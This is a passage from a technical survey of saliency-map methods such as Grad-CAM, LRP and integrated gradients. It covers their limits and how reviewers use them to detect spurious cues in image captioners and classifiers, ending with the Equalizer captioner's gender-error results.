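Selvaraju and colleagues found that the ReLU helped Grad-CAM locate objects in ImageNet photographs. When they used the maps to draw boxes around the objects, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. But the negative values that the ReLU removes may still be useful for reviewing captions. Selvaraju and colleagues take them to indicate confusion between classes that appear in the same picture, and a reviewer of captions is looking for confusion between "man" and "woman".

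The ReLU may remove a large part of the map. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, computed Grad-CAM maps without it for a network that classifies bird species. They selected images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and in every one the negative areas were larger than the positive ones. The original paper had reported the opposite, and they suspect that the two teams drew their maps differently.

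The step at which a method discards negative values also matters. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) measures the correlation between two maps of each photograph, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class. A correlation near 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain.

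| Method | Signs kept until the end | Signs discarded along the way |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.59 | 0.99 (only positive contributions passed back) |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.99 (guided backpropagation) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.69 (absolute values inside the sum) |

Standard Grad-CAM omits the regions that count against a word, but the rest of its map does depend on the word, because positive and negative channels can cancel before the ReLU is applied. Guided Grad-CAM is more limited. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that it inherits the limitations of guided backpropagation, which can fail to highlight inputs that lower the score.

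Some methods take absolute values instead. In the example, the woman would then get a 2 and the board a 6, so the woman would reappear on the map, but as apparent support for "man". Ancona and colleagues left the plain-gradient map out of their comparison because its absolute values don't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. The practice remains common with multimodal language models. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value before averaging over heads and layers. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) computes signed integrated gradients, then takes their absolute values.

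A reviewer can recover the negative values with signed LRP, which shows supporting pixels in red and opposing pixels in blue. Sun and colleagues tested the signs on words that correctly name an object. Little of LRP's negative relevance fell inside the object's box, as it should. With Guided Grad-CAM, much of the negative part fell inside the box too, so its sign does not separate support from opposition. The test does not cover wrong words, such as "man" written for a woman, where the negative relevance ought to fall on the person. Another weakness is that the convolutional layers use the positive-only rule. Khakzar and colleagues got their 0.99 when they used that rule throughout a network. The signed rule in the decoder should reduce the problem, because relevance already depends on the word when it reaches the encoder.

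The counterfactual variant of Grad-CAM reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, the channel weights become −1, 3 and −2. The woman's cell gets −4 + 6 = 2, and the board's cell gets −6, which is set to 0. This map shows the woman, but after the usual rescaling her 2 looks as bright as the board's 6 in the ordinary map.

### Contrastive maps

Suppose the same toy model also scores "woman", with weights of 1 for a person's shape, 2 for long hair and −1 for a board. The woman's cell contributes 4 + 4 = 8 and the board's cell contributes −3.

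| Cell | "man" | "woman" | "man" minus "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (woman) | −2 | 8 | −10 |
| Bottom left (board) | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Total score | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The model chooses "woman" over "man" by one point. A Grad-CAM map for "woman" highlights only the person, so the model seems to have relied on the right evidence. But the contrastive map has −10 on the person and 9 on the board, so the board nearly changed the word to "man", and would have if the woman's hair had been slightly shorter.

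The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives −8 and 6 here, because the ReLU has already set the negative cell in each map to zero. If a program has also rescaled the maps, the result is −1 and 1.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies the same idea to text. It explains why a language model predicts a target word instead of a chosen alternative, the foil, by scoring each earlier word's effect on that choice. For images, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) builds contrastive maps on Grad-CAM's channel weights.

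The best measurements come from image classifiers. The method that Eriksson and colleagues reproduced subtracts from the target's map a weighted average of the maps for all the other classes. The weights are the other classes' shares of the remaining probability. This amounts to explaining the log-probability, since the formula for its gradient rearranges to

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial x} = (1 - p_t)\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

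If "man" has a probability of 0.6, "woman" 0.3 and "person" 0.1, the map subtracts three quarters of the gradient for "woman" and one quarter of the gradient for "person" from the gradient for "man". A log-probability map is therefore already contrastive, but the model's probabilities determine the foil. The map approximates "man" minus "woman" only when "woman" is the main alternative.

For the bird classifier, ordinary maps of the two most likely species looked much alike and differed mainly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. Eriksson and colleagues then blurred each picture except for the regions that a map marked as positive, and compared the probabilities of the top two species:

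| Species favoured by the regions kept | Its share before blurring | After, ordinary Grad-CAM | After, contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

With the same number of pixels kept from each map, only the regions from the contrastive map were enough, on average, to make the classifier score its second choice above its first. Most of the visible evidence for one of two similar bird species also supports the other, as with "man" and "woman", so the result is encouraging for captioners, though the experiment did not test one.

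A contrastive map also leaves things out. In the example, the shape of a person has the same weight for both words and cancels, so the map cannot show why the model mentioned a human at all. The map gives only the board's total of 9, not that 6 comes from raising "man" and 3 from lowering "woman". A reviewer who chooses "woman" as the foil will not learn why the model avoided "person", which may have been the best word for a distant figure in a helmet.

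### Linearisation and saturation

Selvaraju and colleagues call their channel weights a "partial linearization" of the layers above the grid. Like any linearization, it fails badly when the input already contains so much evidence that the score no longer responds to a feature.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the failure with a small network that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$$

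Let $x_1$ be the strength of a beard in the picture and $x_2$ that of a snowboard, both as evidence for "man". When both are fully present, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the score $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ is at its maximum of 1. Their sum is 2, so a slight change to either input leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are 0. Covering only the beard gives $\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$, and covering only the snowboard gives the same score. Covering both lowers it to 0. The gradient and the one-patch-at-a-time occlusion map therefore assign zero importance to each cue, although the two cues together account for the entire score.

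The map in such a case still has bright areas, because rescaling makes the largest remaining value bright, however small it is. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that gradients tend to focus on irrelevant features for this reason. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that Grad-CAM can also give a relevant feature no attribution when the output is close to saturation.

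Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly in this example. With a baseline of zero, it raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. Each input's gradient is 1 until the inputs reach 0.5, where their sum hits its cap, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each cue gets 0.5 and the two add up to the full score. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) gives the same result in a single backward pass by comparing each unit's value with its value on a reference input.

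Integrated gradients and similar methods require a choice of baseline, or reference. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of numerical zero produced different maps for the two networks, because zero stands for black in one encoding and white in the other. With a black image as the baseline, the maps agreed. A baseline should therefore be chosen as a picture and not a number, but the user still has to decide which picture. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases using several references. For the snowboarder, a black baseline produces a map of everything in the scene that affected the score, so a copy of the photograph with the board painted out is closer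 to the reviewer's question.

Gradient-based attribution can also overstate an input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single ReLU unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. When the input is just below 10, gradient times input assigns it a contribution of 0. When the input is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but the method assigns the input slightly more than 10 and offsets this with −10 for the unit's constant term, which heatmaps don't display. Two photographs that look the same to a person can fall on either side of such a threshold.

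Softmax causes a milder kind of saturation. The log-probability's gradient contains the factor $1 - p_t$, which is 0.4 when the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 when it gives 0.99. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change how a single map looks after rescaling. But it varies with the word's probability, so the brightness of two words' maps can't be used to compare the strength of evidence for them. Using logits as the target removes this factor, but not the saturation inside the network.

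### A shift common to all logits

Logits have a weakness of their own. Take a captioner and add the same quantity $g(x)$ to the logit of every word, where $g$ may be any function of the picture. The probabilities do not change:

$$\frac{e^{z_w + g(x)}}{\sum_v e^{z_v + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_w}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_v e^{z_v}} = p(w)$$

However, the gradient of each logit then includes the gradient of $g$. If $g$ is five times the brightness of the sky, the sky becomes prominent in the logit maps for "man", "woman" and "the", but the model still writes the same captions with the same probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own. They list the papers on plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM among those that use logit gradients.

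A contrastive map escapes the argument because $g$ cancels in the subtraction:

$$(z_{\text{man}} + g) - (z_{\text{woman}} + g) = z_{\text{man}} - z_{\text{woman}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret urge caution about log-probability maps because two models can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients. A small, rapid ripple in a function hardly changes its value but can change its slope a great deal.

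Adding five times the sky's brightness to every logit is an artificial example, but a real captioner may learn a common shift by itself, since nothing in training discourages one. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training puts no pressure on a classifier to relate common shifts to image features in any systematic way. However, the bird classifier offers some evidence that the shift can be small. Eriksson and colleagues also subtracted the plain average of the other species' maps, which would remove any common shift completely, and the maps they show hardly changed. A reviewer can run the same check on a captioner by mapping the average logit of the whole vocabulary. If that map is faint compared with the map for "man", the shift has little effect on the latter.

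Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They propose that the logit for a class also behaves like an estimate of how typical the picture is of that class. In experiments with small photographs, strengthening this property during training made the gradients more structured and informative, and weakening it made them less so. If they are right, a logit map for "man" partly shows what makes the photograph typical of pictures of men, which may include features shared with pictures of women. The map could therefore be bright on the person even if that region had no effect on the choice between "man" and "woman".

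Researchers have not settled on which output score to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that papers often leave unclear whether they explain logits or probabilities. It also found that methods in the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities, integration-based methods did better on logits, and results for plain gradients varied. Of the two 2026 papers that take absolute values, *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* uses log-probabilities and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses a logit.

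### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every method with two properties, completeness and linearity, and not just to individual failures like those above. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would receive alone. Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

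The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes within some range around its present value. For spurious features, the user has to decide whether the score reacts to such changes or not. Any rule for deciding from the attributions has a specificity, the rate at which it correctly clears models that do not react, and a sensitivity, the rate at which it catches models that do. Bilodeau and colleagues take each rate for the least favourable model and prove that

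$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss achieves a sum of 1, so no rule based on these attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single pixel whose value is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Completeness forces its attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. In one model, the score climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. In another, it stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1. The pixel gets an attribution of 1 in both models, but near the photograph, changing it slightly has no effect on the first model's score and a large effect on the second's. The proof generalises this construction to show that for any behaviour near the photograph and any attribution, some model has both, because its behaviour between the baseline and the photograph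 can make up the difference.

The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously and that the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include certain piecewise-linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. The theorem limits what a user can conclude without knowing more about the model or its training.

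The theorem also does not cover every kind of map. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always distinguishes models that react from models that do not, if the changes are small enough. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM because it concerns complete methods, whose values must add up to a difference in scores, and Grad-CAM's values need not. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable.

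Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they varied each feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (another local method) sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data such as credit applications, while SHAP and integrated gradients rarely did. On three image datasets, all five methods were close to guessing. This result is troubling, but it covers only single pixels in small pictures, changed by up to 10% of their range. They did not test Grad-CAM, or whether maps do better on regions the size of a whole snowboard, which is what a reviewer wants to know about.

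Another defense of integrated gradients is that it consistently accounts for the difference between the model's outputs for a photograph and a black image. That is enough for a user who wants to know only that difference. The theorem becomes a problem when someone uses the map to answer a different question, such as whether the model's output would change if the board changed.

For that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the model each time. They prove that this works if the score cannot change faster than some known rate. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs give perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so treating each pixel of a snowboard separately would take far too many. Removing the whole board or swapping it for another object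 keeps the number manageable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a newer theorem that concerns spurious correlations more directly. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair. Suppose that men and snowboards appear together so often in the training data that two equally accurate captioners can rely on different cues, one mainly on the person and the other mainly on the board. A faithful ranking puts the person first for one model and the board first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it has to be wrong about one of them or leave the pair unranked. A reviewer who audits one finished captioner can give up stability and ask only for faithfulness, but the finding then applies to that model, and a copy retrained on the same captions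 may rely on something else.

### What one number per region cannot hold

An image map also omits the caption so far, so a reader who sees only the heatmap cannot tell how much those words contributed. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* reports the shares of total attribution that go to the text and to the image, and absolute values are reasonable for that purpose. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) found that the image map for one word may share spatial patterns with the maps for earlier words, including punctuation and connecting words. A bright snowboard in the map for "man" could therefore be left over from an earlier word. The paper combines the maps of the preceding words and uses the result to correct the current word's map.

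A token can also influence the output indirectly, through other tokens. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains models with a fast type of map that counts only each token's direct contribution to the prediction. The paper acknowledges that such maps may be less faithful than those based on gradients or on altering the input.

Regions can also work together. The word "riding" needs both a person and something to ride, which a toy model can represent as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Let the person have strength 1 and the board strength 3, so that the score is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives all the credit to the person, the weaker of the two. The Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects, gives each one half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Setting this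 function beside the earlier one, where either cue was enough, shows what each method can tell apart:

| Method | Either cue is enough: $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (1, 1) | Both are needed: $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Covering one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

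Shapley–Shubik gives two regions the same values whether either one is enough to produce the score or both are needed. Covering one region at a time distinguishes these cases, but the resulting values add up to 0 when either region is enough and 2 when both are needed, although the score is 1 in both cases. To describe how two regions interact, a researcher has to cover each one alone and then both together. A heatmap has only one value per region, so it can't also show the result of covering both.

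Finally, a region has many properties, and a map does not show which of them mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted the person's "face / hairstyle". Both are in the same bright patch, so the maps do not show which one the classifier used. Even a signed map can hide strong influences that nearly cancel. In the 2 × 2 example, the woman's −2 is the sum of +4 for the shape of a person and −6 for long hair, but the map shows only the weak total.

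Splitting the score by feature as well as by place would separate the toy model's +4 and −6. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for words in captions. It uses a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one layer of a model using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. To get each feature's contribution, the method multiplies the feature's activity by the gradient of the word's logit in that feature's direction. On a real captioner, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. Saturation and common shifts can also distort the contributions, because the method uses the gradient of a single logit.

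## Reading individual maps to flag suspect evidence

The most common way to use saliency maps is to look at them one at a time. A reviewer compares each map with its photograph and notes which caption words seem to depend on the wrong part of the image. This requires no object outlines or second model, and the reviewer can start with a handful of photographs.

### The procedure

Suppose a captioner has called a woman on a snowboard "a man". A reviewer would proceed roughly as follows:

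1. Pick a word whose evidence should have a place in the picture. "Man" qualifies, but "is" does not.
2. Compute the map for that word at its position in the generated caption, and write down the word's probability.
3. Ask whether the brightest region is proper evidence for the word. It helps to decide what would count as proper before seeing the map.
4. Collect other captions with the same word, including correct ones, and check whether the same kind of region is bright in their maps.
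5. Turn the pattern into a hypothesis about the training data, such as "most captions that mention a snowboard also mention a man", and check it by counting.
6. Change the data and retrain. Depending on the hypothesis, this may mean correcting labels, cropping out a mark or adding photographs of women on snowboards.
7. Compute new maps, and measure performance on test pictures in which the suspect cue no longer predicts the word.

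Reviewers mostly flag backgrounds, objects that often accompany the one named, and irrelevant marks such as watermarks and logos. A correct answer can also be suspect. In a visual question answering example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a model was asked what a person was hitting and correctly answered "tennis ball", but its map did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the model had answered from context and that such a model might be risky to use in practice.

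### Captions in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues also read whole-caption maps for neuraltalk2, the captioner used in the earlier example of the pizza and the man. In another example, the bright areas covered every kite and person in the scene, although all were small. These examples are reassuring, with no sign of a fault.

In a larger comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues used DenseCap, which picks out regions of a picture and writes a short caption for each. They took five region captions per picture, computed neuraltalk2's map for each caption, and divided the map's average brightness inside the region's box by its average brightness outside.

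| Map | Brightness inside the box ÷ outside |
|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.32 ± 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.27 ± 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6.38 ± 0.99 |

The maps clearly favour the right region, but at a ratio of 3.27, a box covering a tenth of the picture contains only about 27% of the map's total brightness. The comparison shows that the maps change with the caption and tend to highlight the region it describes. However, the captions came from DenseCap and neuraltalk2 only scored them, so the comparison doesn't show which regions neuraltalk2 relied on when it wrote its own captions.

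### The doctor and nurse classifier

In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues carried out the full procedure, from a suspicious map to a retrained model, but on the doctor and nurse image classifier mentioned earlier, not a captioning model. They took a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on held-out search results but scored only 82% on a gender-balanced test set.

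The classifier's Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%.

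Both classifiers correctly labeled one photograph of a nurse, but the first classifier's map highlighted the face, while the retrained classifier's map highlighted the short sleeves. For two doctors whom the first classifier had mislabeled as nurses, the retrained classifier's maps highlighted a white coat and a stethoscope.

These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much the first classifier relied on gender. A classifier that used only gender would be right about 85% of the time on the search results (the average of 78% and 93%) and 50% of the time on the balanced test set. The first classifier scored 82% on the balanced set, so it must have used a good deal of other evidence too.

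The improvement after retraining supports the hypothesis, though the new photographs may have differed from the old ones in more than gender. Counting errors separately for men and women would have revealed the same problem without maps. The retrained classifier may still rely on the wrong evidence. Short sleeves may be a better cue than a face, but they could lead it to misclassify a doctor in scrubs.

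### Source tags, water and picture borders

The best-known discovery of this kind also concerns a classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that statistically summarises many small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small copyright mark.

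About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the researchers who used the benchmark had not noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures significantly weakened that classifier's prediction but left the network's virtually unchanged. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

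Researchers call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer questions. Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and failed when their faces were hidden (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

An anomaly detector learned the same cue. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained it to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures, and some of the detector's maps highlighted the tag. A flaw in a dataset can affect any model trained on it, which is a reason to repair the data and not just one model.

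Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the Fisher vector classifier's maps for ships mostly highlighted water in the lower half of the picture, and that the classifier's performance dropped when they removed the background. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a classifier that recognises cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on ImageNet's carton photographs. Some of the photographs also have timestamps or web addresses, but the classifier is unlikely to use these because the usual cropping removes them. A reviewer should therefore lay the map over the cropped picture that the model received rather than the original file.

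Reading maps by eye can also miss a fault. The neural network in the horse comparison had seemed sound, and the researchers had inspected its maps for all 20 classes. They then applied SpRAy, a program that computes LRP maps for all the pictures of a class and groups the similar ones. For aeroplanes, they found that the network relied partly on padding, the artificial border that makes a picture square. In aeroplane photographs this border was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe reading individual maps as laborious and costly, and say it "does not scale well".

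### Report generators and multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Published examples on current systems come mostly from research papers. The Token Activation Map is closest to the procedure above because it gives a map for every token a multimodal language model generates. Li and colleagues, who introduced it, use it to examine failures on images, videos and visual reasoning, and to compare models.

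*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) studies why multimodal language models report objects that are not in a picture. It shows a form of Grad-CAM map for two correct answers and two hallucinated ones. For one hallucinated answer, the map highlighted an object similar to the one the model wrongly reported, and for the other, it highlighted an irrelevant part of the picture. The paper concludes that hallucination "often stems from misdirected or insufficient attention". Two failures can suggest these explanations but cannot show how often either applies. The maps also use a sum of logits for the answer as the target score, so they do not explain individual words.

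In medical report generation, a model writes a radiologist's report from an X-ray or scan. A heatmap shown beside the report may come from a different model, even though it appears to explain the report. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-LLaVA*, tested a generator that writes reports on bone and joint X-rays. Three non-radiologist physicians read 116 examinations with and without the generated report and Grad-CAM maps. The maps came from a fracture classifier, not from the language model that wrote the report.

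When physicians had both the generated reports and the maps, their accuracy in detecting fractures rose from 88.2% to 94.3%, and the share of fractures they found rose from 76.6% to 94.3%. Lee and colleagues note that they cannot attribute the benefit to the reports alone, because the physicians never saw the reports without the maps. The study supports using the two together as an aid to diagnosis, but it does not show that the maps help anyone judge why the generator wrote a particular sentence. A map could mark the correct bone while the report names the wrong side, and some of the generated reports did name the wrong side.

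*RL-ACRGNet* (2026) presents a chest X-ray report generator along with Grad-CAM heatmaps. It divides each heatmap into six regions of the chest to locate the disease, and offers the result as evidence that the system is effective. However, if the model relied on a tube or a label on the film rather than the disease, the heatmap would highlight that instead.

*GreenRFM* (2026) is more cautious. It presents maps that highlight the wrong place, from a radiology model that matches scans with text. For anasarca, a general swelling caused by fluid, the maps often highlighted the bladder, which also contains fluid. For an enlarged spleen, they often highlighted the liver too. The paper suggests that the model may compare the sizes of the two organs, or may have learned that enlarged spleens and livers tend to occur together. Comparing sizes would be a sensible method, while relying on the co-occurrence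 might be a spurious correlation, but both would produce the same map. A researcher could distinguish between them by testing the model on patients with an enlarged spleen and a normal liver.

### Rates and the selection of examples

A collection of suspicious maps does not show how common a fault is, because reviewers tend to choose cases that are wrong, striking or easy to explain. Authors also choose which maps to publish. Lee and colleagues show heatmaps beside three largely correct reports, but none beside their example of a failed report, which missed a dislocated shoulder.

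When Selvaraju and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for single words on 1,000 randomly sampled COCO images, the brightest point fell on the right kind of object only 30.0% of the time. The chosen kite and pizza examples make Grad-CAM look much more reliable. Selection alone does not explain the gap, because the test on random images used a different captioner. The 30.0% figure is still a better guide than a few chosen examples to what a reviewer should expect from a single-word map.

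A reviewer can draw captions at random, but a small sample easily misses a rare fault. If a fault is visible in 3% of maps, a random sample of 20 will miss it more than half the time, and a sample of 100 will miss it about 5% of the time. Even a large sample shows only how often a region is bright, and the model may rely on that region more or less often than that.

### Colour scales and plausible maps

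A map's colours can make a weak effect look convincing. Programs usually rescale each map separately, so a reader cannot compare the strength of effects across maps. If the largest value is 6 in a map for "man" and 0.03 in a map for "his", the brightest spots look the same, although one effect is 200 times as large. Printing the original maximum and the word's probability beside each map, or using one colour scale for the whole set, would reveal the difference. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), which rescales its Grad-CAM maps in the usual way, calls them "qualitative" and warns that they do not guarantee correct localisation.

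A map can look sensible even when the model gives the word almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that a classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. It is also a warning for reviewers, because the map locates the dog correctly without showing that the classifier has rejected the label.

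People also make mistakes when they read maps. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers maps made from photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation; guessing would give 50%. In a second study, workers compared maps from two classifiers that had both given the correct answer, and on average they rated the more accurate classifier as more reliable. Maps therefore convey some information about a model's quality. But the study did not test whether the workers could identify a spurious cue, and people may prefer maps that highlight the object they expect.

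### One map as the start of an inquiry

Defenders of reading single maps can accept most of these criticisms because they think a map is useful if it suggests a test that nobody had thought of, even if it proves nothing. Their best example is the source tag. High benchmark accuracy had concealed the model's reliance on it, and a researcher who counted errors by breed or background would have had no reason to count tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that testing a model on every possible variation of its input is impractical. A map can narrow the search to a few variations, such as removing the tag.

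Researchers have used the same approach with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text and provides the image encoder for many multimodal language models. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), maps indicated that CLIP relied on text within pictures. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers inserted a logo into every picture in a set of truck photographs, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

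*RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, similarly distinguishes heatmaps from edited images, which let researchers test a suspected cue directly by removing or altering it.

The defence works only for maps that look suspicious. A map that highlights a snowboard gives the reviewer something to test, but the reviewer may stop at a map that highlights the person because it gives no reason to look further. The researchers missed the aeroplane borders because nothing in the maps they had inspected by eye prompted them to test the padding.

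## Comparing maps with the outlines of people and objects

A reviewer reading maps by eye has to judge whether each one highlights the right region. COCO includes hand-drawn outlines of people and many kinds of object, so a program can check thousands of maps by testing whether the bright region lies inside the outline. The best-known study to do this is *Women also Snowboard* (2018). Burns and colleagues trained a captioner called Equalizer to choose gender words based on the person rather than the surroundings, then used saliency maps to check whether it did.

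### Training Equalizer

Burns and colleagues' caption-mining rule labelled about three images "man" for every one it labelled "woman". A captioner can do well on test images with the same imbalance by favouring "man", so they also drew a balanced test set with 500 images of each label. All their captioners start from the same network, trained on COCO for a million steps, and then train for another 500,000 steps on the labelled images. The captioners differ in the training objective used in this second stage.

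Ordinary training rewards a high probability for each word of the human caption. Equalizer adds two further terms, or losses, which training tries to make small. The Appearance Confusion Loss uses the outlines. For each training image $I$, a program fills the person's outline with the image's average colour, which gives an altered image $I'$. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss is the gap between the two probabilities:

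$$L_{AC} = \big|\, p(\text{woman} \mid w_{<t}, I') - p(\text{man} \mid w_{<t}, I') \,\big|$$

The snowboard is still visible in $I'$, so a captioner that has learned to associate snowboards with men gives "man" a higher probability than "woman", which increases the loss. If "man" gets 0.5 and "woman" gets 0.2, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.35 or both are 0.01 and "person" gets nearly all the rest.

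The Confident Loss uses the unaltered image and needs no outlines. Where the human caption has "woman", it is

$$L_{Con} = \frac{p(\text{man} \mid w_{<t}, I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid w_{<t}, I) + \epsilon}$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The two words change places where the caption has "man". Probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person" give a loss of 0.4. So do 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93. The loss therefore pushes the captioner to separate the two gender words without pushing it to use either.

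The full loss adds the terms, each averaged over the training batch, and gives the Appearance Confusion Loss ten times the weight of the others:

$$L = L_{CE} + 10\,L_{AC} + L_{Con}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues trained one captioner with the ordinary loss alone, one on data resampled to contain as many women as men, and one that weighted errors on gender words ten times as heavily.

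### Fewer wrong genders and more neutral words

An error here is a caption that calls a woman a man or a man a woman. Neutral words such as "person" do not count as errors. The first two columns give the overall error rate on each test set, and the others give the outcomes for each gender on the original set. All values are percentages.

| Captioner | Error, original set | Error, balanced set | Women: correct / wrong / neutral | Men: correct / wrong / neutral |
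|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 12.83 | 19.30 | 46.28 / 34.11 / 19.61 | 75.05 / 4.23 / 20.72 |
| Resampled data | 12.85 | 18.30 | 47.67 / 33.80 / 18.54 | 75.89 / 4.38 / 19.72 |
| Gender words weighted ×10 | 13.56 | 16.30 | 60.59 / 29.82 / 9.58 | 87.84 / 6.98 / 5.17 |
| Confident Loss only | 7.57 | 10.10 | 56.18 / 16.02 / 27.81 | 67.58 / 4.15 / 28.26 |
| Equalizer | 7.02 | 8.10 | 57.38 / 12.99 / 29.63 | 59.02 / 4.61 / 36.37 |

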